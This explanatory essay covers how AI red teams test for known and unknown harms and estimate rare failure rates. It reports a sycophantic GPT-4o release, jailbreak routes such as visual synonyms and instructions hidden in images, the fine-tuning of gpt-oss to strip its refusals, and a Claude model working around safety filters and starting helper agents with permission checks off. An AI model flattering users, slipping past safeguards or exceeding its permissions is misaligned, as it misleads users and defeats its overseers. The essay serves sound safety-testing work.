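# Testing AI Models for Known Harms and Searching for Unknown Ones: How to Elicit and Measure Rare, Severe Failures

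## Known harms, unknown harms and rare failures

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to learn how it can. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term's formal use to the 1960s, when the US military modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour with a "red team". Computer security adopted the term, and AI developers took it from there. Red teaming an AI model mostly means sending it prompts (the questions, instructions or files a user might supply) and studying its responses. Testers check whether the model can cause harms that somebody has already described, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and search for failures that nobody has thought of. Both tasks get much harder when a failure is so rare that a few thousand test prompts never produce it, and so severe that a single case matters.

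An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how a failure can get through a full set of planned tests. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a new version of its GPT-4o model that was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before launch. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions run before a release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking freely with each candidate model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing.

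No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against the good test results and launched. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday 28 April the company began returning all users to the earlier version. It later called the launch the wrong decision and started adding sycophancy tests to its process. One suspected cause was a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If that is right, the A/B test relied on much the same kind of approval that had made the model sycophantic, so it could hardly have served as a check.

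A known risk is a harm that someone described before testing started, so testers can write a test for it. An unknown risk is a kind of harm, or a route to a known harm, that nobody had described by then. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability or behaviour that it has but doesn't show by default, for instance by rewording a request or drawing many answers to it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in early 2025 after a workshop on AI testing that people often confuse elicitation with red teaming. A chemist who coaxes a model through a synthesis to find out how much it knows is doing elicitation, while a tester who tries to get the same synthesis past the model's refusals is red teaming and will probably need elicitation to succeed.

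By these definitions, sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's staff had discussed it for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Nobody had measured how sycophantic the new version was.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Testers may not know what harm to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the first tests of GPT-4o's speech. Red teamers found that the model sometimes replied in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. Earlier text-only models could not produce speech, so tests written for them could not have covered this.

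Testers may also know about a harm but miss a route to it. OpenAI had built defences against sexually explicit pictures into its image generator, DALL-E, but red teamers got past them with what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, which are roughly requests for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deployment. A missed route can have worse consequences. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that failings it had already described in milder form had led its models to attack real computer systems, in a test situation that its pre-release testing had not anticipated.

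Developers may also know about a failure without knowing how often it happens. Operators of large chatbots know that some users write to the chatbot during a mental health crisis, when a bad answer is dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the reported figures significantly. The figures also count only the dangerous situations, so how often the model answers badly in them has to be estimated separately.

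How much extra testing helps depends on what the tester doesn't know. Running more prompts of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of how often a known harm occurs, but does very little to uncover a harm that nobody thought to include in the question set.

A failure can be unknown without being rare. In one harmless case, many people saw a behaviour before anyone described it as a pattern. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models often put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that launch. No failing evaluation revealed the habit. Users complained of an oddly familiar tone, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. The 175% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how common the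 word was, and the habit did not look alarming at first. The company and its users noticed an even bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's employees spotted the habit at once when they began testing GPT-5.5 in the company's coding tool.

A rare harm can also be a known one, with a definition and an approximate rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) defined disempowerment potential as the risk that a conversation leads people to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really theirs, or to actions against their own values. They then searched for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This rate covers potential harm visible in transcripts, since the researchers could not observe what happened in people's lives. Among conversations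 that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher than usual share of thumbs-up ratings, a worrying finding that closely fits the GPT-4o episode.

### Unusual prompts and unusual answers

A failure can be rare because the prompt that triggers it is unusual. For example, a model might fail only on an odd combination of language, topic and document format, but fail on it every time. A failure can also be rare because an ordinary prompt seldom triggers it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and one in several thousand may be harmful.

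Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate these two sources of rarity with what they call the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows the behaviour in question. A single answer only shows whether the behaviour occurred that time, but a tester can estimate the probability by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting how many show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%. Some of these prompts requested dangerous instructions, and the model refused on most attempts but occasionally answered.

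Larger swings are easy to find in small models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four openly available models, twenty times each. Larsen kept the wording fixed and varied only the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Depending on the model, the response to between 18% and 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Part of this variation came from the AI model that Larsen used to classify the answers, which was not perfectly consistent. The four models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and the unstable requests were disproportionately about copyrighted text, where it is debatable what counts as harm. The percentages therefore do not carry over to frontier models, although random sampling can change their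 answers too. Twenty draws can expose only the more common changes, so a harmful answer that comes up once in 10,000 draws would almost certainly have been missed.

How many tries would bring it out? Suppose each try fails with probability p, independently of the others. One try passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tries pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is what remains:

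1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 tries has about a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries, a 63% chance in 10,000 and a 95% chance in 30,000. More than a third of tests with 10,000 tries would therefore miss it, although people tend to assume that this many tries would guarantee seeing it.

Jones and colleagues point out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. If a failure occurs on one prompt in 10,000, a thousand-prompt test will miss it about nine times in ten, but a service that answers a billion prompts will produce around 100,000 failures. The difference in scale is enough to cause this, even if neither the model nor its users change between testing and release.

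The formula needs two assumptions that testers often break. The tries must be independent, which a thousand rewordings of one question are not. They must also come from the same mix of prompts that real users send, because p is the failure rate for that mix. Prompts always differ in how likely they are to elicit a failure, so Jones and colleagues replace (1 − p)^n with the product of each prompt's chance of passing.

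The source of rarity matters even when p is the same. Suppose model A fails every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, while model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any prompt. Ordinary users would meet failures equally often with either model, and a tester who draws 10,000 fresh prompts from real use has a 63% chance of catching either one. If the tester instead repeats a single everyday prompt 10,000 times, the chance of catching model B is still 63%, but model A will almost certainly show no failures. The models differ even more under attack, because anyone who finds model A's bad prompt can produce the failure at will. In that case p no longer predicts how often failures occur, since it describes ordinary use.

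### Why red teams do both jobs, and how well

Red teams both test for known harms and search for new ones. OpenAI describes its own as testing "robustness against known harms" and uncovering potential new risks. One reason to do both is that finding new harms helps teams define them and build tests for them. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), writing for Microsoft's AI Red Team in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, observe that benchmarks, the standard question sets used to score models, can measure only notions of harm that already exist. When a model gains a new ability, someone has to explore it before there is anything to score. For example, the Microsoft team suspected that newer models were more persuasive, so it connected one to speech software and built a working automated phone scammer.

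The other reason is that testing for known harms and searching for unknown ones overlap in practice. A red teamer trying to beat a known safeguard reads each answer and adapts, which a fixed question set doesn't allow, and may notice something unexpected along the way. The instructions can emphasize either kind of work. Ahmad and colleagues describe giving testers open-ended instructions and freedom to explore when the aim is to understand new risks, and fixed topics with defined threats when it is not.

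Experts disagree about how well red teams find unknown harms. In September 2023, the policy research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held an online workshop to inform the British government before that autumn's AI Safety Summit. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants found red teaming useful for assessing known and medium-term risks, but weak at identifying unknown risks and chronic ones, which build up slowly. Ahmad and colleagues, by contrast, put the discovery of novel risks first among the purposes of red teaming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats the absence of open exploration as a defect, and gives the chipmaker NVIDIA 10% for its handling of red-team findings because the company's procedure covers only risks it had specified beforehand.

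The voice imitation and the visual synonyms show that red teams find problems nobody foresaw, but not what share of them, since nobody can count the ones they miss. A method can regularly turn up surprises and still miss most of them. There are reasons to think the share is low. When a failure appears only in rare or critical situations, it is often unclear how to look for it, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out. Time pressure makes this worse. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that testers with limited time kept returning to whichever topic easily produced harmful answers, so harder topics could go completely untested. They argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

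The workshop's doubt about chronic harms looks well founded. Some of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues describe, such as people having the model script every message in a romance, spanned 50 to 100 or more exchanges. A tester who starts a new conversation for each attempt will not see them. The GPT-4o episode is slight evidence against the workshop's doubt about unknown risks, because the only warning before launch came from people talking to the model without a script.

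CSET argues that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that none does. One harmful transcript is enough to prove a weakness, but a model can still have one after any number of clean transcripts. A modest number is especially weak evidence, since the thousand-prompt test above comes up clean nine times in ten on a model that does fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same point in the *International AI Safety Report* and add that red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws. CSET recommends treating a result as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, and complains that people commonly take it for an assurance of safety.

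Several recommendations from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) aim to make testing more informative. To test a model's safeguards, testers could also attack a version without them and measure how much a successful prompt must change to work on the guarded version. Testers could examine whole products, because a model connected to a search engine or other online services can fail in ways the model alone would not. They would need to repeat the tests regularly, since models and safeguards change. CSET also wants a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish good practice, because companies reveal little about how they test.

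It suggests looking for unforeseen harms by supplementing red teaming with limited releases to real users, which are more open-ended and show how people actually behave. OpenAI had run a small trial like this on the GPT-4o update, but the results misled the company because the trial recorded whether people liked the answers. A limited release can expose an unexpected harm only if someone also reads the model's answers.

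## Choosing what to test by likelihood and severity

No team has time to test for every harm, so testers usually rank harms by risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest version multiplies the two:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

Suppose a chatbot can cause two kinds of harm. Harm A occurs once in 1,000 conversations and does 1 unit of damage each time, where a unit might be an hour of wasted work. Harm B occurs once in 100 million conversations and does 1 million units of damage each time. The expected damage per conversation is 0.001 units from A and 0.01 units from B, which is ten times as much. Over a billion conversations, A happens about a million times and does about a million units of damage, while B happens about ten times and does about ten million.

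A tester who reads a random sample of 10,000 conversations will see A about ten times, while B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at all. Ranking problems by what turns up in the sample would put A at the top of the list and almost certainly leave B out. A larger sample is a poor remedy, because a 95% chance of seeing B even once takes nearly 300 million conversations, and someone has to judge each of them. The extra reading also adds little about A, since ten sightings are enough to estimate its rate to within roughly a third, and quadrupling the sample only halves that error.

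Multiplying likelihood by severity has the weakness of treating a million small losses as equal to one enormous loss, even though people can recover from wasted hours but not from some disasters. A tester may reasonably give extra weight to harms that spread quickly or are irreversible, even when their expected loss is no higher.

### Matching the tactic to the harm

The right test depends on how common and how severe a harm is, and on whether anyone has named it yet.

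| Case | Tactic | Question it answers | What its result cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure common enough to appear in a sample | Representative sampling, with prompts that resemble real use | How often does this happen to ordinary users? | Whether rarer failures exist, or what a determined attacker could obtain |
| A severe harm that someone has named | Worst-case elicitation, with the strongest realistic means | Can anyone get the model to do this? | How often it happens in ordinary use, or, after a failed attempt, whether a better attempt would work |
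| Harms that nobody has named | Open-ended testing, without a fixed list | What goes wrong that nobody expected? | How common a discovered failure is, or how many others remain |
| A known failure whose acceptability depends on a very small rate | Rare-event estimation, which infers the rate from indirect evidence | Is the rate below the acceptable limit? | Whether the assumptions behind the estimate hold, or what the rate would be for other prompts |

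Suppose a company is preparing a chatbot to answer patients' questions for a chain of clinics. Giving the wrong opening hours is a common but minor mistake, so the team samples a few thousand realistic questions and counts the errors. Giving instructions for making a nerve agent would be catastrophic, but hardly any patient will ask for them, so the team hires a chemist to try to extract them from the chatbot.

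Approving a fatal combination of medicines is a harder case. This failure is easy to foresee and can happen without an attacker. The decision to release may depend on whether it happens once in 100,000 answers or once in 100 million. The team can't determine this by counting failures, so it must estimate the rate indirectly. The team also asks nurses and some outsiders to use the chatbot however they like for several days, because its own list of risks may be incomplete.

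The chemist may succeed even if the model has a low error rate on the sampled questions, and that success would not mean that ordinary patients are in danger. Findings from one test often give testers a reason to run another. After OpenAI's red teamers heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice, the company could measure how often that specific failure occurred.

Sample size should also depend on how often the failure is likely to occur. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's AI Red Team tested an image generator for gender stereotypes. The team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures per prompt are enough to reveal a stereotype that appears in a large share of them, but too few to reveal a rare one.

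### When someone wants the failure

The likelihoods so far apply to users who are not trying to make the model fail. An attacker can repeat a request until the harmful answer appears, or search for a wording that reliably produces it.

A low probability of success makes an attack expensive for someone who simply repeats a request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average and pays c/p. Suppose every attempt has the same 1 in 100 million chance of producing harm B. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, one success costs about $100,000 on average. That would deter a prankster, but perhaps not a criminal group that expects to make millions. The attacker must also recognise a successful answer and avoid being blocked, so a developer can raise the cost by limiting requests and closing suspicious accounts.

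If B depends on an unusual prompt instead, the attacker only has to find the prompt once and can then reuse or share it with almost no effort. Microsoft's team found an easy method of this kind in a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team put the malicious instructions on an image. Testing a sample of ordinary typed requests would not have revealed this weakness.

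Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that a sufficiently long prompt can elicit any output a language model has some chance of producing. Such a prompt may be very hard to find, so they borrow computer security's goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They judged that most models were still cheap to break. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that the success rate of attacks on safeguards had been falling but remained relatively high.

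For deliberate misuse, testers therefore need to ask who would want the harm and how much they could spend on it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, takes this approach. Its safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers. Its rules against model theft define one class of attacker as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

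The likelihood of a failure in ordinary use still matters for accidents. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it inadvertently than when a user works to extract it, and complain that most safety research concentrates on attackers. A severe failure may therefore need separate estimates of how often ordinary users encounter it and how much effort it takes to cause deliberately.

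### Risk matrices and numerical thresholds

Many organisations rank harms with a risk matrix instead of calculating expected harm. The matrix is a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands, and each cell is given a priority. The EU code accepts this method and gives "unlikely" combined with "high" impact as an example of an adequate estimate. Cohere, an AI developer, rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high.

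A simple matrix shows what can go wrong. Suppose a harm's likelihood scores 1 if it occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, 3 if it occurs in at least one in 1,000, and 2 in between. Its severity scores 1 below 100 units of harm, 3 above 10,000, and 2 in between. Its priority is the product of the two scores. Harm C, introduced here, occurs once in 50,000 conversations and causes 200 units of harm.

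| Harm | Rate per conversation | Cost | Matrix score | Expected harm per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.001 |
| B | 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.01 |
| C | 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.004 |

The matrix ranks C first, although B's expected harm is two and a half times C's. It also ranks A and B equally, although their expected harms differ tenfold. If B caused a billion units of harm instead of a million, its score would still be 3.

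In the 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that a risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. It can even do worse than random choice when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the pattern that makes rare AI failures hard to plan for. A matrix is still quick to fill in, and doing so makes people state their judgments where others can dispute them. This makes it reasonable for starting a discussion about priorities, but it is a poor basis for final decisions about extreme harms.

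The alternative is to state the acceptable risk as a number. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends combining probability and severity over a period of time, such as a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. For a service that handles a billion conversations a day, any of which might independently cause such a disaster, this limit works out at about one disaster in 36 trillion conversations, which is too rare for any developer to check by counting failures.

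An analyst would have to estimate this by multiplying four figures: how many people want to cause such damage, what share of them would ask the model for help, how often it would help them, and how often they would succeed only because of that help. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81.

The main objection to numerical thresholds is that such inputs are guesses. In the opening example, nobody could have measured B's rate with an ordinary test. B's expected harm would be a tenth of A's if the guess is 100 times too high, and a thousand times A's if it is 100 times too low. In either case, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain no instance of B at least 99% of the time. Bengio and colleagues report a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging AI risks. They add that AI developers' safety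 frameworks typically don't set explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power.

SaferAI found that none of the 12 developers it studied expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Some specify how severe a harm would have to be, but not how large a chance of it they would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

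SaferAI argues that a company without a stated risk limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders cannot easily examine it. Publishing a number also lets outsiders see if the company later loosens its limit. When a company declines to estimate a risk, people can mistake the unmeasured risk for a small one. Cohere, for instance, excludes radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks from its framework partly because research on their likelihood is immature. The state of the research justifies distrusting any particular estimate, but it is a weak reason to stop investigating those risks.

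Rough estimates are more useful for choosing tests than for declaring a model safe. A planner can check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the order of priorities. B's rate would have to be ten times lower than assumed for A to rank equally with it. If the experts' estimates of B's rate span a factor of 1,000, narrowing that range is more useful than refining the estimate for A.

The EU code partly avoids the problem by requiring companies to define risk tiers by what a model can do, which testers can measure more directly than the chance of a catastrophe. Companies must add a safety margin to allow for errors, such as testers failing to draw out the model's full abilities. The code still calls for estimates of probability and severity, though these may be qualitative.

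### Dividing the budget

Planners also have to divide their time between targeted tests and exploration. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't prescribe a ratio, but they base an order of work on the more than 80 operations that Microsoft's team had carried out on over 100 products by October 2024. They start with the damage a product could do in the setting where people will use it. The same model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and mistakes in the summaries would be far more dangerous.

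The team then works backwards from the damage to the ways someone could cause it, leaving out attacks that only work on more capable models. For example, larger models can often read instructions written in base64, a code that turns text into seemingly random characters. A smaller model may not understand the code, so testing it with such instructions would probably waste time.

The team recommends trying simple attacks early. Some sophisticated methods use the model's internal calculations to construct a harmful prompt, but they need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. Real attackers tend to use simpler tricks, which the team found often worked just as well. Starting with simple attacks suits products that face ordinary criminals. For a harm that might attract a government or a well-funded group, testing only simple attacks would understate the danger.

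Automation makes targeted tests less work. Microsoft's open-source tool, PyRIT, varies prompts, runs known attacks and scores the answers. Running these tests at scale helps Microsoft's red team estimate how likely a particular failure is. People still set priorities, define new harms and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine. For example, to study how a chatbot treats people in distress, testers played users who had lost a loved one or who spoke of harming themselves. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. Partner teams at Microsoft run the standard safety benchmarks, so the red team can look for harms that the benchmarks don't cover.

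This is one company's experience, with no comparison to teams that divided their effort differently. Starting from possible damage also helps only with damage that someone can imagine, and Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that damage is often hard to anticipate.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose starting much earlier, before anyone builds a system. They object that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in existing models and has lost its original purpose of questioning a plan's assumptions. They would have a mixed group ask whether the problem needs AI at all, how adversaries might exploit the system and what it must never do. Such meetings take few resources compared with a testing campaign, and may expose a bad idea while it is still easy to drop. However, discussion alone is less likely to uncover surprises like GPT-4o's voice imitation.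 Majumdar and colleagues argue from experience in cybersecurity and from systems theory, so we don't yet know how many harms early questioning would catch.

Exploration is easily cut when it shares time with targeted tests. A targeted test produces a score that managers can compare with a limit, while a week of exploration may produce nothing. Feffer and colleagues found that time pressure also narrows the search. A planner can guard against both problems by reserving time for exploration before the targeted tests begin and by assigning testers to different areas. A model that has gained a new ability, such as speech, probably needs more time for exploration. Updates to familiar models need some too, since an update introduced GPT-4o's sycophancy.

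### What the EU code requires

The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. CSET describes the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the legal duties behind it either way. They have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

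Signatories must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks, starting from threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and considering incidents, near misses and lessons from models already in use. Public mental health is among the examples they must draw on, so the list could include the risk of a chatbot feeding users' delusions. Signatories then decide which of the listed risks are systemic, which broadly means that they arise from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

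The code also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This testing is part of analysing risks the company has already identified, and is meant to improve the understanding of those risks. A tester exploring a model's hacking abilities may find an unrelated harm, but the clause does not clearly require anyone to explore without a particular risk in mind. The code leaves the discovery of new kinds of risk mainly to the list-making stage, which can draw on earlier findings about the model but does not explicitly require exploratory tests.

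The code states that evaluation teams should have enough computing power, staff and engineering support, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and methods, but does not specify how much of that time should go to exploration.

A company does not need outside evaluators for a model that it considers as safe as an earlier one. This applies only if the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. These conditions offer little protection if the risk arises in a way that nobody foresaw.

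### How developers' frameworks score

SaferAI graded the safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks that 12 companies published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It first posted the assessment in December 2025 and later revised it. To get a high mark on identifying unknown risks, a framework must commit the company to a dedicated search before release, by both its own staff and outsiders. It must also explain why the searchers have enough time, access and expertise.

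The table lists those scores with two others, one for watching for new risks after release and one for showing that the company's tests match the efforts of likely attackers.

| Company | Identifying unknown risks before release | Monitoring for new risks after release | Matching attackers' elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 0% |
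| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 75% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Even Amazon, at 10%, barely addresses the subject in its framework. Amazon and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, say that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions possible tests for "emerging risks". Several companies that score zero here do well on elicitation, so their written commitments are much stronger for harms they have already named. Meta is the exception for monitoring after release, with fairly detailed plans to detect new risks and add them to its assessments.

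The scores measure written commitments, which can differ from what companies do. OpenAI gets 0% although discovering novel risks comes first in its account of external red teaming. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI gave no credit for work outside the frameworks because a company may since have stopped doing it. A company that searches for unknown risks without having committed to it can also quietly cut that work when a release is late.

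SaferAI's grades also involve judgment, and the organisation helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's marks are for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Identifying unknown risks counts for only 5% of the overall grade.

The criteria for choosing which risks to track can exclude new harms. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria under which a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria help a company concentrate on catastrophes, but testers cannot measure a harm that nobody has described. A harm that builds slowly and that people could still reverse would fail the last condition, however many users it affected.

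## Testing for a known severe harm

Testers have to measure indirectly whether a model would help with a biological attack, because they can't let anyone attempt one. They describe the path from the model's answers to the damage, pick the steps where a model could make a difference, and build safe tasks that resemble those steps. They then use worst-case elicitation to get the strongest performance they can from the model, ask experts to judge it, and compare it with what people achieve without the model.

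### Ability, inclination and safeguards

A model may be able to do something harmful, may tend to do it unprompted, and may do it for a user despite the safeguards. Each possibility needs a different test, and a good result on one test can hide a bad result on another.

To measure ability, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, called a helpful-only version, which developers share only with selected testers. To measure inclination, testers give the model ordinary work and watch for harmful acts that nobody requested. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes such monitoring during the company's own use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check, or started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic concluded that the model did this to finish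 a user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

Testing safeguards requires trying hard to defeat them in the finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports ability and refusals separately. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant to measure how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign, and a variant with its ordinary training to measure how often it refused malicious requests.

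SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found a fault in an OpenAI model by testing it in several configurations. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a version with no biological safeguards, a version without classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and versions with every safeguard planned for the public release. The fully protected versions always refused to help with evading biosecurity screening, but an early version without classifiers rarely refused, so the classifiers had been responsible for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. A tester with access only to the public product would have seen it refuse every request both before and after the update.

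### From the model's answers to the damage

"Help with biological weapons" is too broad to test, because different attackers need different kinds of help. Anthropic splits it into two cases, CB-1 and CB-2. In CB-1, the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon. In CB-2, the model replaces one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Novices lack routine laboratory knowledge, so testers can check for CB-1 by asking the model why an ordinary experiment failed. A well-funded team already has that knowledge, so to check for CB-2, testers have to look for original ideas and good judgment.

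The choice of steps also depends on the kind of attack. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss model before release. The biology questions covered the whole process of creating a biological threat, from the idea to its release. In cybersecurity, the researchers expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations, so their hardest cybersecurity test measured whether the model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

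A proxy task requires the same skill as a dangerous step but produces nothing dangerous. For one OpenAI proxy task, biologists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used and that weren't available online. They introduced errors and described how the experiment would turn out, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. The final set has 52 procedures with three questions each. Twelve independent experts answered one question per procedure, which gave OpenAI a human baseline. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer kind of proxy, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

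Testers should decide what score would worry them before they see any results. Anthropic set a threshold of 0.80 for two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities, although it admits that nobody can be fully confident either way. The threshold for CB-2 is vaguer. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model's successor did not cross it, but complains that the company hasn't made clear which results would count as crossing it.

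### Playing a well-equipped attacker

OpenAI had a special reason to test gpt-oss hard because it is an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, retrain it and run it without OpenAI's supervision, and the company can't recall it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could retrain the larger version to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known threat.

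Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to do what such an attacker might do.

They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure what it knew. After the full biological training, it scored above the experts' mark of about 20%.

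Tools let a model look things up, run programs and check its work. Web browsing and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement in biology. Browsing rarely helped in cybersecurity, where the model didn't try it in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%.

Worked examples show a model what a good solution looks like, so they should help most when the model has the skill but misunderstands the task or approaches it badly. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions to hacking challenges, but gpt-oss's scores did not improve.

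More attempts help an attacker who can tell success from failure. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, so success is obvious. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need up to 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. Someone following a laboratory procedure waits much longer and spends more to find out whether an answer was right. Taking the most common of many answers avoids the need to check each one, but it did not raise the model's biology scores.

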